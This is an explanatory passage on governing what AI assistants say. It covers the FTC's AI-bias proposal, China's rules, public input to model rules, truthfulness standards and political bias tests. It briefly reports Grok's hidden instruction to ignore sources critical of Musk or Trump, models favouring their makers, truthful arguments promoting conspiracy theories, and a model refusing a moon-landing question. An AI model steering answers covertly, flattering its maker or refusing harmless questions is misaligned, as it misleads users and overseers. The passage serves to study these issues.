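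They are right about the technology, as the six answers to the rent-control question also show. But a company can still deceive people about the choices it made. Newspapers have no unedited version either, but readers could fairly complain if a politician had secretly paid for the front page.

Free speech is the more serious obstacle. In Moody v. NetChoice, the Supreme Court held that it is not the government's job to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". Mike Masnick relies on that passage in Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026). In Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller argues that what the FTC calls steering is what the Supreme Court calls editing.

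The FTC itself took this view in 2004, when it declined to challenge Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced". Its chairman, Timothy Muris, explained that the agency would have had to evaluate the news itself, a "task the First Amendment leaves to the American people, not a government agency". TechFreedom, a think tank, similarly argues that promises of fairness and balance aren't objectively verifiable. The Fox case is an imperfect precedent for AI, because viewers could watch the channel and judge its balance for themselves, whereas someone who gets a private answer from an assistant can't see what it tells everyone else.

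Purnell and Thierer compare AI assistants to video games, which can express political values without a warning on the box. They argue that players can read reviews and AI users can look up published tests of political bias. The comparison is weak because people ask assistants for factual advice, such as which medicine to choose, and hardly anyone uses video games for that. Published tests help, but they can reveal only the kinds of slant that someone has thought to test for.

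Another objection, from Public Knowledge and its co-signatories, is that the FTC's statement gives no evidence of what customers expect, such as surveys or complaint data. They also point out that the FTC's footnotes quote companies making different promises. xAI sells Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", while Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure". Customers who choose between them presumably know that developers have different aims.

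The small survey by Neumann and colleagues provides some of the missing evidence. Most participants already knew or suspected that companies give assistants hidden instructions, though people can know that such instructions exist without knowing what they contain.

The disclosure requirement has its own problems. Fentonmiller gives the example of Truthly, a chatbot that advertises its Catholic worldview and also promises to tell users the truth. He fears that the FTC would find those messages contradictory and the disclosure therefore ineffective. That seems unlikely, because few people who choose a Catholic chatbot will be surprised by Catholic answers. But the FTC wants a company to declare that it puts something else ahead of accuracy, and a company that sincerely believes its worldview is true would deny doing so.

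Public Knowledge and the other two groups call this a compelled profession of belief. Courts are more tolerant when the government makes companies disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information", so the groups suggest requiring companies to disclose facts that already exist, such as the text of a system prompt. They would also consider requiring standard summaries of each model and, once the tests are good enough, benchmark scores.

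The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of assuming that any attempt to correct a discriminatory system makes it less accurate. Such corrections often make a system more accurate. Amazon found that a recruiting tool it was developing was biased against women, and an employer looking for the best candidates would want that fixed. Arnold & Porter read the FTC as making a narrower claim, that a correction is deceptive only if it departs from what users expect and the company doesn't disclose it. On that reading, fixing the recruiting tool would not be deceptive.

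### When the judge of accuracy is wrong

The hardest objection to answer is that the government enforcing accuracy may itself be wrong. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories give two examples. A World Health Organization committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now tells the public that this conclusion is "not an evidence-based claim". Joe Biden won the 2020 election, but a White House memorandum of April 2025 accuses a former official of "falsely and baselessly" denying that it was rigged. An assistant that answered correctly on both subjects would contradict the administration that wants to police its accuracy.

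The FTC might never bring a case over vaccines or the 2020 election, but if courts accepted its theory, later commissioners would have the same power. Public Knowledge and the others warn that a commission with different politics could use it against answers on climate science or American history, and they promise to object just as strongly if that happened.

Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment doesn't protect, and not editorial judgment. On that view, a company could give its assistant any slant it liked, as long as it didn't hide the slant while advertising the opposite. This is a good reply, and critics such as Public Knowledge and its co-signatories concede that ordinary deception law may apply if a company says its product does one thing and secretly designs it to do another.

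The remaining dispute is mostly about proof. In February 2025, Grok had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, while xAI was promoting it as truth-seeking. An investigator could compare the instruction with the marketing without deciding whether either man had spread misinformation. If the FTC pursued only cases like this, where documents show a hidden aim, many of the objections would be much weaker. Purnell and Thierer would probably still object, because officials would be judging whether a model matches its stated ideology.

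When the only evidence is the answers themselves, somebody in government has to decide what an undistorted answer about slavery or immigration would be before they can show that an AI's answer is an ideological distortion. The FTC admits in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

### Would the policy displace Colorado's law?

The FTC also claims that its reading of Section 5 can override state law. It reasons that no state can require a company to deceive its customers, so a state law that does is "impliedly preempted", meaning that it gives way to federal law even though Congress never said so. The FTC's main example is Colorado's revised Artificial Intelligence Act.

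From January 1, 2027, that law will cover automated tools that materially influence decisions about things like jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers will have to document their tools, and businesses using them will have to notify the people affected. When someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, the act also determines how to divide fault between the developer and its customer. According to Public Knowledge and the others, a developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for.

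None of this dictates what a chatbot must tell anyone, but the FTC worries that fear of lawsuits might lead a developer to quietly adjust its model's outputs to avoid unequal results between groups. The developer could disclose the adjustment, which the FTC itself says would remove the deception. If a company can obey both laws by disclosing the adjustment, it is hard to show that they directly conflict. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC could use a looser test, under which a state law gives way if it is an obstacle to the purpose of a federal one. The agency might argue that Colorado's law pushes developers into changes that are difficult to disclose fully.

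A similar attempt to use a policy statement failed in court. The Federal Communications Commission adopted a statement on internet freedom in 2005 and later tried to enforce its principles against Comcast, a cable company that had interfered with some customers' file sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the commission's order in 2010, ruling that statements of policy "are not delegations of regulatory authority". Trump's December order also asked for draft legislation to override state AI laws, and there would be little need for that legislation if an FTC statement could override them.

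Some critics of the FTC share its dislike of state regulation. Purnell and Thierer complain that more than 1,800 AI measures are pending across the country, most of them in the states, and agree with the FTC that Colorado has gone too far. But they want Congress to set a national framework, and they see a basic difference between a state imposing an ideology on companies and a company choosing its own.

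### Pressure without a ruling

The FTC may not need to win in court to change what assistants tell people. An investigation is expensive even for a company that has done nothing wrong, so a cautious developer might adjust its answers to avoid one. Lawyers call this sort of informal coercion "jawboning". A vague standard makes it easier because no company can be sure it complies. Masnick reports that a former FTC lawyer sarcastically asked the agency to publish a quarterly "schedule of values" telling companies which opinions to hold.

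Public Knowledge and its co-signatories expect the FTC to favour some companies over others. Grok's behaviour in 2025 fits the proposal's description of steering fairly well, yet they know of no federal investigation or penalty against xAI over it. The Department of Defense awarded the company a $200 million contract shortly after Grok's "MechaHitler" posts. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered agencies to stop using its technology.

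This comparison suggests bias at the FTC but can't prove it, because other parts of the government made those decisions, and Trump's complaint about Anthropic also concerned the terms it set for military use of Claude. The FTC's February 2026 warning to Apple News is more direct evidence. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the agency told Apple that its selection of news stories could deceive its users. The FTC was applying much the same theory to choices that newspaper editors make every day.

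Jawboning has opponents in both parties. In June 2026 the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would allow lawsuits against federal officials who coerce AI providers into adding, altering or removing generated speech. The bill would protect developers from officials, but it would not help a user whose assistant has a slant the developer chose.

### China's rules for generative AI

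China has gone much further than the United States in letting the state decide what an assistant may say. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The measures also prohibit discrimination, obscenity and some kinds of false information, so parts of them would be uncontroversial almost anywhere.

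An earlier draft would have required everything a model generated to be true and accurate, which no developer could have achieved. The final text keeps the political duties, but on accuracy it requires only that providers take effective measures to improve it.

In China, an AI provider whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. In February 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee set out what the assessment should involve, and a national standard has since built on its work. The committee listed 31 risks, beginning with violations of core socialist values, and told companies to write at least 2,000 test questions covering them. At least 90% of the answers to a sample of 1,000 or more of these questions had to be acceptable.

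The committee also limited how often a model could refuse political questions. Companies needed a set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it had to refuse 95% of them. They needed another 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes, and it could refuse no more than 5% of those. To pass, a model therefore had to give acceptable answers about the political system.

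State control also begins earlier, with the training data. Under the same requirements, developers had to reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or harmful by official standards. The state-scripted news that Waight and colleagues traced easily passes that filter. Companies then check the answers as they are delivered. In January 2025, users of the Chinese assistant DeepSeek saw it start to answer sensitive questions and then delete what it had written.

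The Chinese government defends such controls as necessary for social stability. Anyone can read the main requirements, as with the rules Anthropic and OpenAI publish, but people in China have no safe way to contest them. Many Americans have already said publicly that the FTC is wrong about accuracy, and they can also fight it in court.

The effects extend beyond China. In September 2025 a testing centre in the US Department of Commerce reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. A rival government chose those narratives and judged the answers, so the exact ratio deserves some caution, but a higher rate is what one would expect from developers who have to pass China's assessment.

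The American and Chinese approaches differ most on disclosure. Under Vought's memo and the FTC's proposal, a company can keep a slant if it is open enough about it. In China, a chatbot that argues for Taiwan's independence is illegal even if the company discloses that slant.

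## When the public or an independent body decides

An assistant has to answer questions about the company that built it and the government that regulates it, and neither is a good judge of those answers. One alternative is to ask the public how assistants should behave. Another is to set a standard of honesty and have an independent body enforce it.

### Why ask the public?

The case for public decisions rests on legitimacy. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues that people affected by a policy should have a say in it and be able to learn the reasons for it. OpenAI or Google can decide what its AI tells users is true without a public vote, and that decision can affect more people than most national laws do.

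People who disagree about values may still accept a fair procedure. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who thinks AI developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, not for the one true moral theory. A landlord and a tenant will probably never agree on how much the security of current residents matters, but both might accept an assistant's rule about it if they had an equal chance to shape it.

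Written rules also give the public something to argue about. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that a constitution is much easier to understand and debate than the many individual ratings by paid workers that otherwise shape a model.

### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot. The sample resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, but the researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on each other's statements through Polis, an online tool. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training couldn't implement, which left 275 statements.

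They didn't simply keep the most popular ones. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement $s$ received a score for consensus across the groups:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

The score multiplies the estimated chance that a member of one group agrees with a statement by the corresponding chance for the other group. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with would score 0.72 and just miss, although it would easily win an ordinary vote.

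*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is only partly right, because either of the two groups can block a statement. But a small minority spread across both groups gets little protection. A rule that harmed 5% of each group would still score 0.9 if everyone else liked it.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on accessibility for people with disabilities and on objectivity. They asked for answers that reflect all sides and are "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic".

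Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used. The models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists believe it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model declined to answer political opinion questions more often.

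The researchers had no direct way to measure how well either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how well such a model follows any specific principle. The public's constitution also had no rule for when two principles conflict. On climate change, for instance, reflecting all sides can make an answer less objective, and the model had to resolve that conflict itself.

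These were research models, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, about respecting disability rights. That is a small change for an exercise that produced 95 distinct ideas, but outsiders can trace it.

### OpenAI's survey

In 2023, OpenAI began by funding outside teams to experiment with public input. By February 2025 it was running its own pilot studies with around 1,000 people. It published its results that August in *Collective alignment* (2025), which covers just over 1,000 participants in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States.

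Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking, without having to read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

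The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If OpenAI measured agreement on which of two replies was better, a random ranking would have scored 50%. The model had also been trained on human preferences before the study, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably affected how it applied the rules. Its rankings might have matched people's because of that training, regardless of what the Model Spec says.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It said the adopted changes would appear in the next Model Spec. Its internal reviewers weighed each proposal against safety policy, existing product plans and risks that participants had not considered. Someone judging a single political message, for example, has no reason to think about a campaign sending millions of them. That is a fair reason for internal review, but the review also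 let OpenAI overrule the public on the kind of question where the company's power most needs a check.

OpenAI was less likely to change rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec. It also never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it admits that a process with so many automated steps may not give the results enough legitimacy. OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of work to help keep humanity in control of AI.

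### Meta's weekend of discussion

A survey records first reactions, and few people have thought much about where a chatbot should get its information. A deliberative poll gives them time to think. It surveys a representative group of citizens before and after they study balanced material, discuss it and question experts. (A benchmark called DeliberationBench uses such polls as a yardstick for whether an AI's influence on people is fair.)

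In October 2023 Meta held a community forum about chatbots with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States worked through 38 proposals in one weekend. A control group of 1,108 people answered the same surveys without discussion. For some of the proposals, the table gives the share of participants who supported each one afterwards.

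| Chatbots should… | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use globally recognised sources, such as the World Health Organization | 77% | 84% | 83% | 65% |
| Use sources from the user's national organisations | 69% | 51% | 61% | 59% |
| Reflect national organisations' views, whatever their human rights record | 44% | 30% | 34% | 39% |
| Reflect those views unless they conflict with human rights or marginalise groups | 61% | 70% | 68% | 62% |
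| Cite local media and national guidance, even against the developer's values | 62% | 71% | 75% | 64% |
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 30% | 25% | 38% | 34% |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 83% | 81% | 88% | 78% |
| Use online activity to personalise replies | 65% | 32% | 59% | 43% |
| Use online activity with the user's permission | 83% | 58% | 80% | 71% |

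People were mostly comfortable with personalisation if they had agreed to it, and discussion made them more wary of personalisation done without their knowledge. Among Americans, support for using past conversations without telling the user fell from 44% to 34% after discussion. Majorities everywhere also wanted chatbots to cite local and national sources that contradict the developer's values. Doing so would give companies like Meta much less discretion.

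These answers don't provide a complete rule. Most American participants approved of both international and national sources. Those sources can conflict, as the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now do on vaccines and autism. A chatbot could report both positions, but the poll results don't determine which one it should treat as correct.

In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Meta's governance director, Broxmeyer (2024), said the company was publishing the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. She also promised another forum. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa took part in a forum in October 2024 on how AI agents, which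 carry out tasks for people, should personalise what they do. Meta's forums were advisory, so majority support for a proposal didn't oblige the company to change its chatbots.

### Judging statements instead of intentions

A vote can't settle a factual question such as whether rent control reduces the supply of housing, however well a company consults the public. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that independent institutions hold AI systems to a higher standard of truthfulness than the law sets for people.

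Laws against human falsehoods often require an intention to deceive. That works badly for AI, because it is unclear what a model believes or intends, if anything. Evans and colleagues therefore distinguish between two properties:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Honest:} \quad & \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)) \\
\text{Truthful:} \quad & \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))
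\end{aligned}$$

If regulators required only that a system be honest, meaning that it states only what it believes, a developer could comply by training its model to believe convenient falsehoods. A company could also build a product from several models, so that the one talking to customers sincerely repeats a falsehood that another part of the system has the information to correct. Outsiders can check whether a system is truthful, meaning that it states only what is true, by comparing its statements with the world, without working out what the model believes.

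No system can avoid every error, so the proposed standard targets "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. Suppose an AI selling hats says they block nearly all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type. Evaluators would first establish how likely the claim is to be true, using everything known by the time of the evaluation. They would then put similar AI systems in the same situation. If almost all of them described the hats more accurately or admitted they didn't know, the AI selling the hats was negligent.

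The comparison is with AI systems in general, so a company can't excuse a false claim by using a weak model. The standard also gets stricter as AI improves.

On contested questions, evaluators would allow opinions but penalise overconfidence. An assistant would probably fail if it said "Rent control never reduces housing supply", and would probably pass if it said it doubted that rent control reduces supply but added that most studies find it does. It could even suggest that the Earth is flat, provided it made clear that almost every scientist disagrees.

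### Before release and after

Evans and colleagues describe two kinds of institution that could apply this standard. One, a certifier, would test a system before release, measuring how often it states negligent falsehoods and searching for the worst ones. It would need thorough access to the system and a way to ensure that the company releases the version that was tested. If a model states one negligent falsehood in every 1,000 replies, even a rough estimate of that rate takes thousands of test conversations, so software would have to do most of the checking.

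An adjudicator would rule on statements people challenge after an AI is released. It would need recordings of what the AI said and the power to penalise violations. Cheap software could handle most complaints, leaving expert panels or juries of ordinary people to examine the hardest ones. It makes sense to have both certifiers and adjudicators, because certifiers can't anticipate every question users will ask and adjudicators see only the replies that somebody challenges.

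But all six replies about rent control from the start of this reference could pass, including the one the landlords paid for, because none contains a false statement. Evans and colleagues would also like AI to avoid misleading people with true statements, but they think that standard is too vague to enforce at first. Leaving that standard out matters because, in experiments by Costello and colleagues, a model told to use only truthful arguments could still promote conspiracy theories.

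Evans and colleagues' remedy is to ask follow-up questions. The tenant could ask the assistant whether a day of independent research would change her mind, or whether an independent auditor would call its last answer misleading. If it falsely answered no, the adjudicator could punish that answer. This cleverly turns an omission into a falsehood, but it protects only users suspicious enough to ask. Evans and colleagues also suggest having software ask such questions during certification, which would help other users.

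### Their warning about capture

People would have a strong incentive to seek control of a body that decides which AI statements are false. Evans and colleagues warn that politicians might appoint sympathetic judges, whose rulings could then serve as precedents or help train the AI that makes later rulings, so an early error could last for years. Those in control could use an adjudicator to censor individual claims, or a certifier to reject any model that hadn't learned the official view.

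They suggest several safeguards. AI systems should be free to express almost any opinion with suitable caveats, even if the caveat is that the adjudicator would probably call the opinion false. Banning such statements would be a sign that the system was going wrong. Rulings should depend more on evidence than on precedent, and evaluators should revisit them. There could also be several evaluating bodies, or a decentralised one modelled on Wikipedia.

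Evans and colleagues concede that having several bodies makes it more likely that somebody captures at least one. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 10% chance of capture. The chance that at least one falls is 41%, but the chance that a majority falls is under 1%. Five bodies are much safer than one if a company needs approval from most of them, but much less safe if it needs approval from only one of its choice. A determined government would probably go after all five at once, though, so the chances would not be independent.

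### A legal duty to take care

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, worry more about small errors and omissions than about outright lies. They call the problem "careless speech". An answer to a factual question is careless if it sounds authoritative but has a defect such as a factual error, missing context, one-sided sources, no sign of uncertainty or references that don't support it.

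This is a much broader category than negligent falsehoods. The reassuring reply to the tenant and the landlords' reply would both count as careless because of what they leave out.

Wachter and colleagues compare the harm to environmental damage, because each careless answer does little but the effects add up across a society. Most laws on harmful speech require an identifiable victim. European product liability rules, for example, mainly compensate people for losses such as injury or damaged property, and a slightly one-sided answer about history causes neither. Some EU and national rules require accuracy from particular groups, such as researchers and advertisers, but Wachter and colleagues found no general duty on AI companies to tell the truth.

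The most promising precedent they found is a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Google's autocomplete had suggested the words "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed a businessman's name, although he had no connection with either. The court held Google responsible for these suggestions, even though they came from other users' searches, because people expect suggestions to have some real connection to what they typed. But Google had to act only after someone complained, and the case depended on damage to the man's reputation, which a slanted answer about rent control wouldn't cause.

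Wachter and colleagues therefore propose a new legal duty to minimise careless speech. AI companies would have to use diverse and representative sources, report publicly on how they align their models with the truth, and involve local people on especially contentious topics. The University of Oxford (2024) also lists practical steps, including openness about training data, built-in fact checking and confidence scores.

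Wachter and colleagues follow the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in asking how people test a claim. A good process involves no coercion or deception, gives participants equal standing and lets anyone object. Under this approach, no public or private body would be the sole judge of what is true. Popularity isn't enough to establish a claim either, and one of their main complaints is that language models tend to repeat whatever appears most often in their training data.

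A legal duty avoids a ministry of truth, but somebody must still decide when a company has broken it. Every answer leaves something out, and Wachter and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer is careless. In practice a court would have to decide which omissions matter, and courts are part of the state. The duty would be easier to enforce if courts looked mainly at the company's conduct, such as whether it tested for one-sided sources and corrected errors it knew about.

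### Small panels, powerful sponsors and unchecked checkers

Who takes part in public input is a bigger problem than how many people do. Critics often say that a thousand people can't speak for millions, but a truly random sample of that size would usually be within about three percentage points of the whole population. For Meta's forum, the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people who had already joined its panels, and only 9.4% of them completed the process. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by age, gender and education and consider them representative. But people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may have unusual views about them, and weighting can't fully correct for that. OpenAI's participants also had to read English.

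The sponsor's control over the questions is harder to fix. Meta picked the countries, OpenAI picked the prompts, and the public constitution's researchers wrote 21 statements to get people started. The researchers argue, plausibly, that their examples made little difference among 275 statements. A company that writes the whole agenda has more influence because it can leave out awkward questions, such as whether advertisers should be able to pay for recommendations.

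The company can also ignore the panel's answers. One remedy would be to have an independent organisation run the panel and make the company promise in advance to adopt each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing. Ireland offers a stronger model. A citizens' assembly there, which had no power to change the law itself, recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a binding referendum in 2018.

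Independent certifiers also need oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later collapsed, and the banks selling those investments paid for the ratings. An AI certifier that depends on developers for its income would have a similar reason to be lenient, and the same worry applies to the outside evaluators now working inside some AI companies. Evans and colleagues mention a possible solution in which a government sets the standard and licenses private regulators to enforce it. Competition between regulators might keep costs down, but it would also let developers shop for the most lenient one unless the government checked the regulators' work.

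Checking a certifier doesn't have to lead to an endless chain of checkers. Scientists, courts and journalists correct one another without any of them having the last word, and outsiders could repeat a certifier's tests if it published them.

### Values for the public, facts for experts

The most obvious objection to letting the public decide is that majorities can be wrong about facts. The usual reply is that the public should choose the goals and experts should work out how to meet them. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) applied this idea to AI answers about mental health. Members of the public agreed on objectives for the answers, and mental health experts wrote rules for achieving them.

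Rent control suits this approach fairly well. A citizens' panel could decide that answers about housing should always cover the effects on both current and future residents. Economists could then report those effects, and an independent body could check whether assistants mention them. A tenant who asked would still have to decide which group matters more, but a landlords' association could not quietly remove either group from the answer.

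The approach is weaker when people disagree about which experts to trust, as with vaccines. A panel of citizens shouldn't have to evaluate dozens of medical studies, but it could choose a rule for such cases. For example, it might decide that when official bodies disagree, an assistant should tell the user so and explain which side the published research supports. The panel wouldn't need medical training to choose this rule, but someone with training would have to check how assistants apply it. Their decisions would bind an assistant's developer only if it agreed to follow them or the law required it to.

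## Whether neutrality and fair influence can be measured

A company, a government or a citizens' panel can tell an assistant to be fair, but someone then has to check whether it is. Vought's memo lets agencies ask vendors for the results of political bias tests but doesn't specify which tests count. Researchers have tried to measure fairness by analyzing the text of the answers, how people with different politics perceive them, and how they affect people's opinions. These tests can give conflicting results, and each relies on somebody's decision about what counts as a side, a fact or a fair process.

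### Grading the answers

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that the company built in three steps. It first wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics from American politics and culture, with five versions per topic, from charged liberal to charged conservative. On the US border, the neutral version asks about security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". It then defined five kinds of bias:

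- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- echoing and amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

Finally, one of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 thinking, scored each reply from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst scores for older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias. Emotionally charged questions produced the most bias, especially liberal ones. The sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero.

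OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real replies show any sign of political bias. That figure covers replies on all topics, including recipes and spreadsheets. If one reply in 100 concerned politics, up to 1% of the political replies could be biased. OpenAI's own rules determine which refusals are valid, so the test mostly measures whether ChatGPT does what OpenAI wants. People who think those rules are slanted will learn little from a good score.

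Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair requests the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two replies are equally deep, engaged and well supported. It separately records whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

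In Anthropic's November 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude had the advantage of a system prompt that asks for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic used system prompts where they were public and admits that they can noticeably change the result.

Using Claude to grade Claude is a weakness, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But graders that agree can still miss the same problems. Claude and GPT-5 differed most on Llama 4, the worst-scoring model. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of Llama 4's replies when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but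 hadn't done what the user asked.

Pradhan and colleagues found that a model can write equally good essays for both sides of an issue and still lean one way when a tenant asks about rent control. Anthropic's test also stops after one reply, so it can miss changes during a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models cover a narrower range of views once a user reveals a belief. OpenAI leaves web search out of its test, though the choice of sources can slant an answer.

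Both tests concentrate on American politics in English. OpenAI says early results suggest that the main kinds of bias are the same elsewhere, but *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that a model's neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. The tests also measure bias between left and right, so they would miss a model's bias towards the company that made it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI are comparatively favourable to their own makers when they discuss corporate controversies. It points to a tension in Claude's constitution between being even-handed and avoiding harm to Anthropic's reputation.

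A stricter paired test gave much worse results. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models' replies about paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. An AI judge looked for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side. Seven leading models scored between 25% and 47% for consistent tone. The models were newer and the scale was different, so we can't conclude that models got worse after Anthropic's test, but ratings of even-handedness evidently depend a great deal on what the grader looks for.

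In one example from Phan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote a ten-part critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering narrower criticisms. The difference is striking, but pairing the two religions is itself a political judgement, since treating Islam as the left's counterpart to Christianity makes some sense in American politics and very little in Egypt. Phan and colleagues warn that a model can earn a high score for tone by hedging everything, so they score helpfulness separately.

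Changing the type of question can also change the result. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested 66 models using material from Swiss politics, including Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters with parties. It concluded that a model's measured political bias depends on the instrument used.

### Asking people on both sides

Companies could instead ask the people they are trying to treat fairly. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a study in which 10,007 Americans compared anonymous replies from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford's business school, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18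 of the 30 questions.

The agreement between parties is important because people with strong views tend to see even balanced coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. If that effect alone explained the results, Democrats would have reported a Republican slant. The study also found that simply telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans.

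An answer can avoid a perceived slant by saying nothing useful. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, therefore define a neutral answer as one that people on both sides approve of as much as possible, and equally. Let $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ be the two sides' average approval of an answer $y$. They first discard any answer that could please one side more without pleasing the other less. From the set $P$ that remains, they choose

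$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|.$$

Discarding the weaker answers matters because an answer that everyone hates equally would otherwise count as perfectly neutral.

They tested this definition with 7,434 Americans and 20 disputes over values, such as abortion and the death penalty. Participants gave their position on an issue, then rated a reply to a question adapted from a Reddit post. For the balanced version, GPT-5.4 wrote a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

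| Reply | Approval on the conservative side (0 to 1) | Approval on the liberal side (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
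| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced reply was best by this definition on 60% of issues. Grok's default reply was almost as even, but both sides liked it less. Balance lowered approval surprisingly little on average, though conservatives' approval dropped by 26% on abortion when the reply included the other side. One participant objected that "there are not two sides of this coin" on school vouchers.

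People were poor at noticing a slant in their own favour. On average, they rated a reply that argued only their side at most 2% higher for fairness than the balanced one. If they had judged fairness separately from agreement, they should have rated the one-sided reply much lower. A company that surveys only satisfied users could therefore mistake agreement for neutrality, which is a good reason to compare ratings from both sides.

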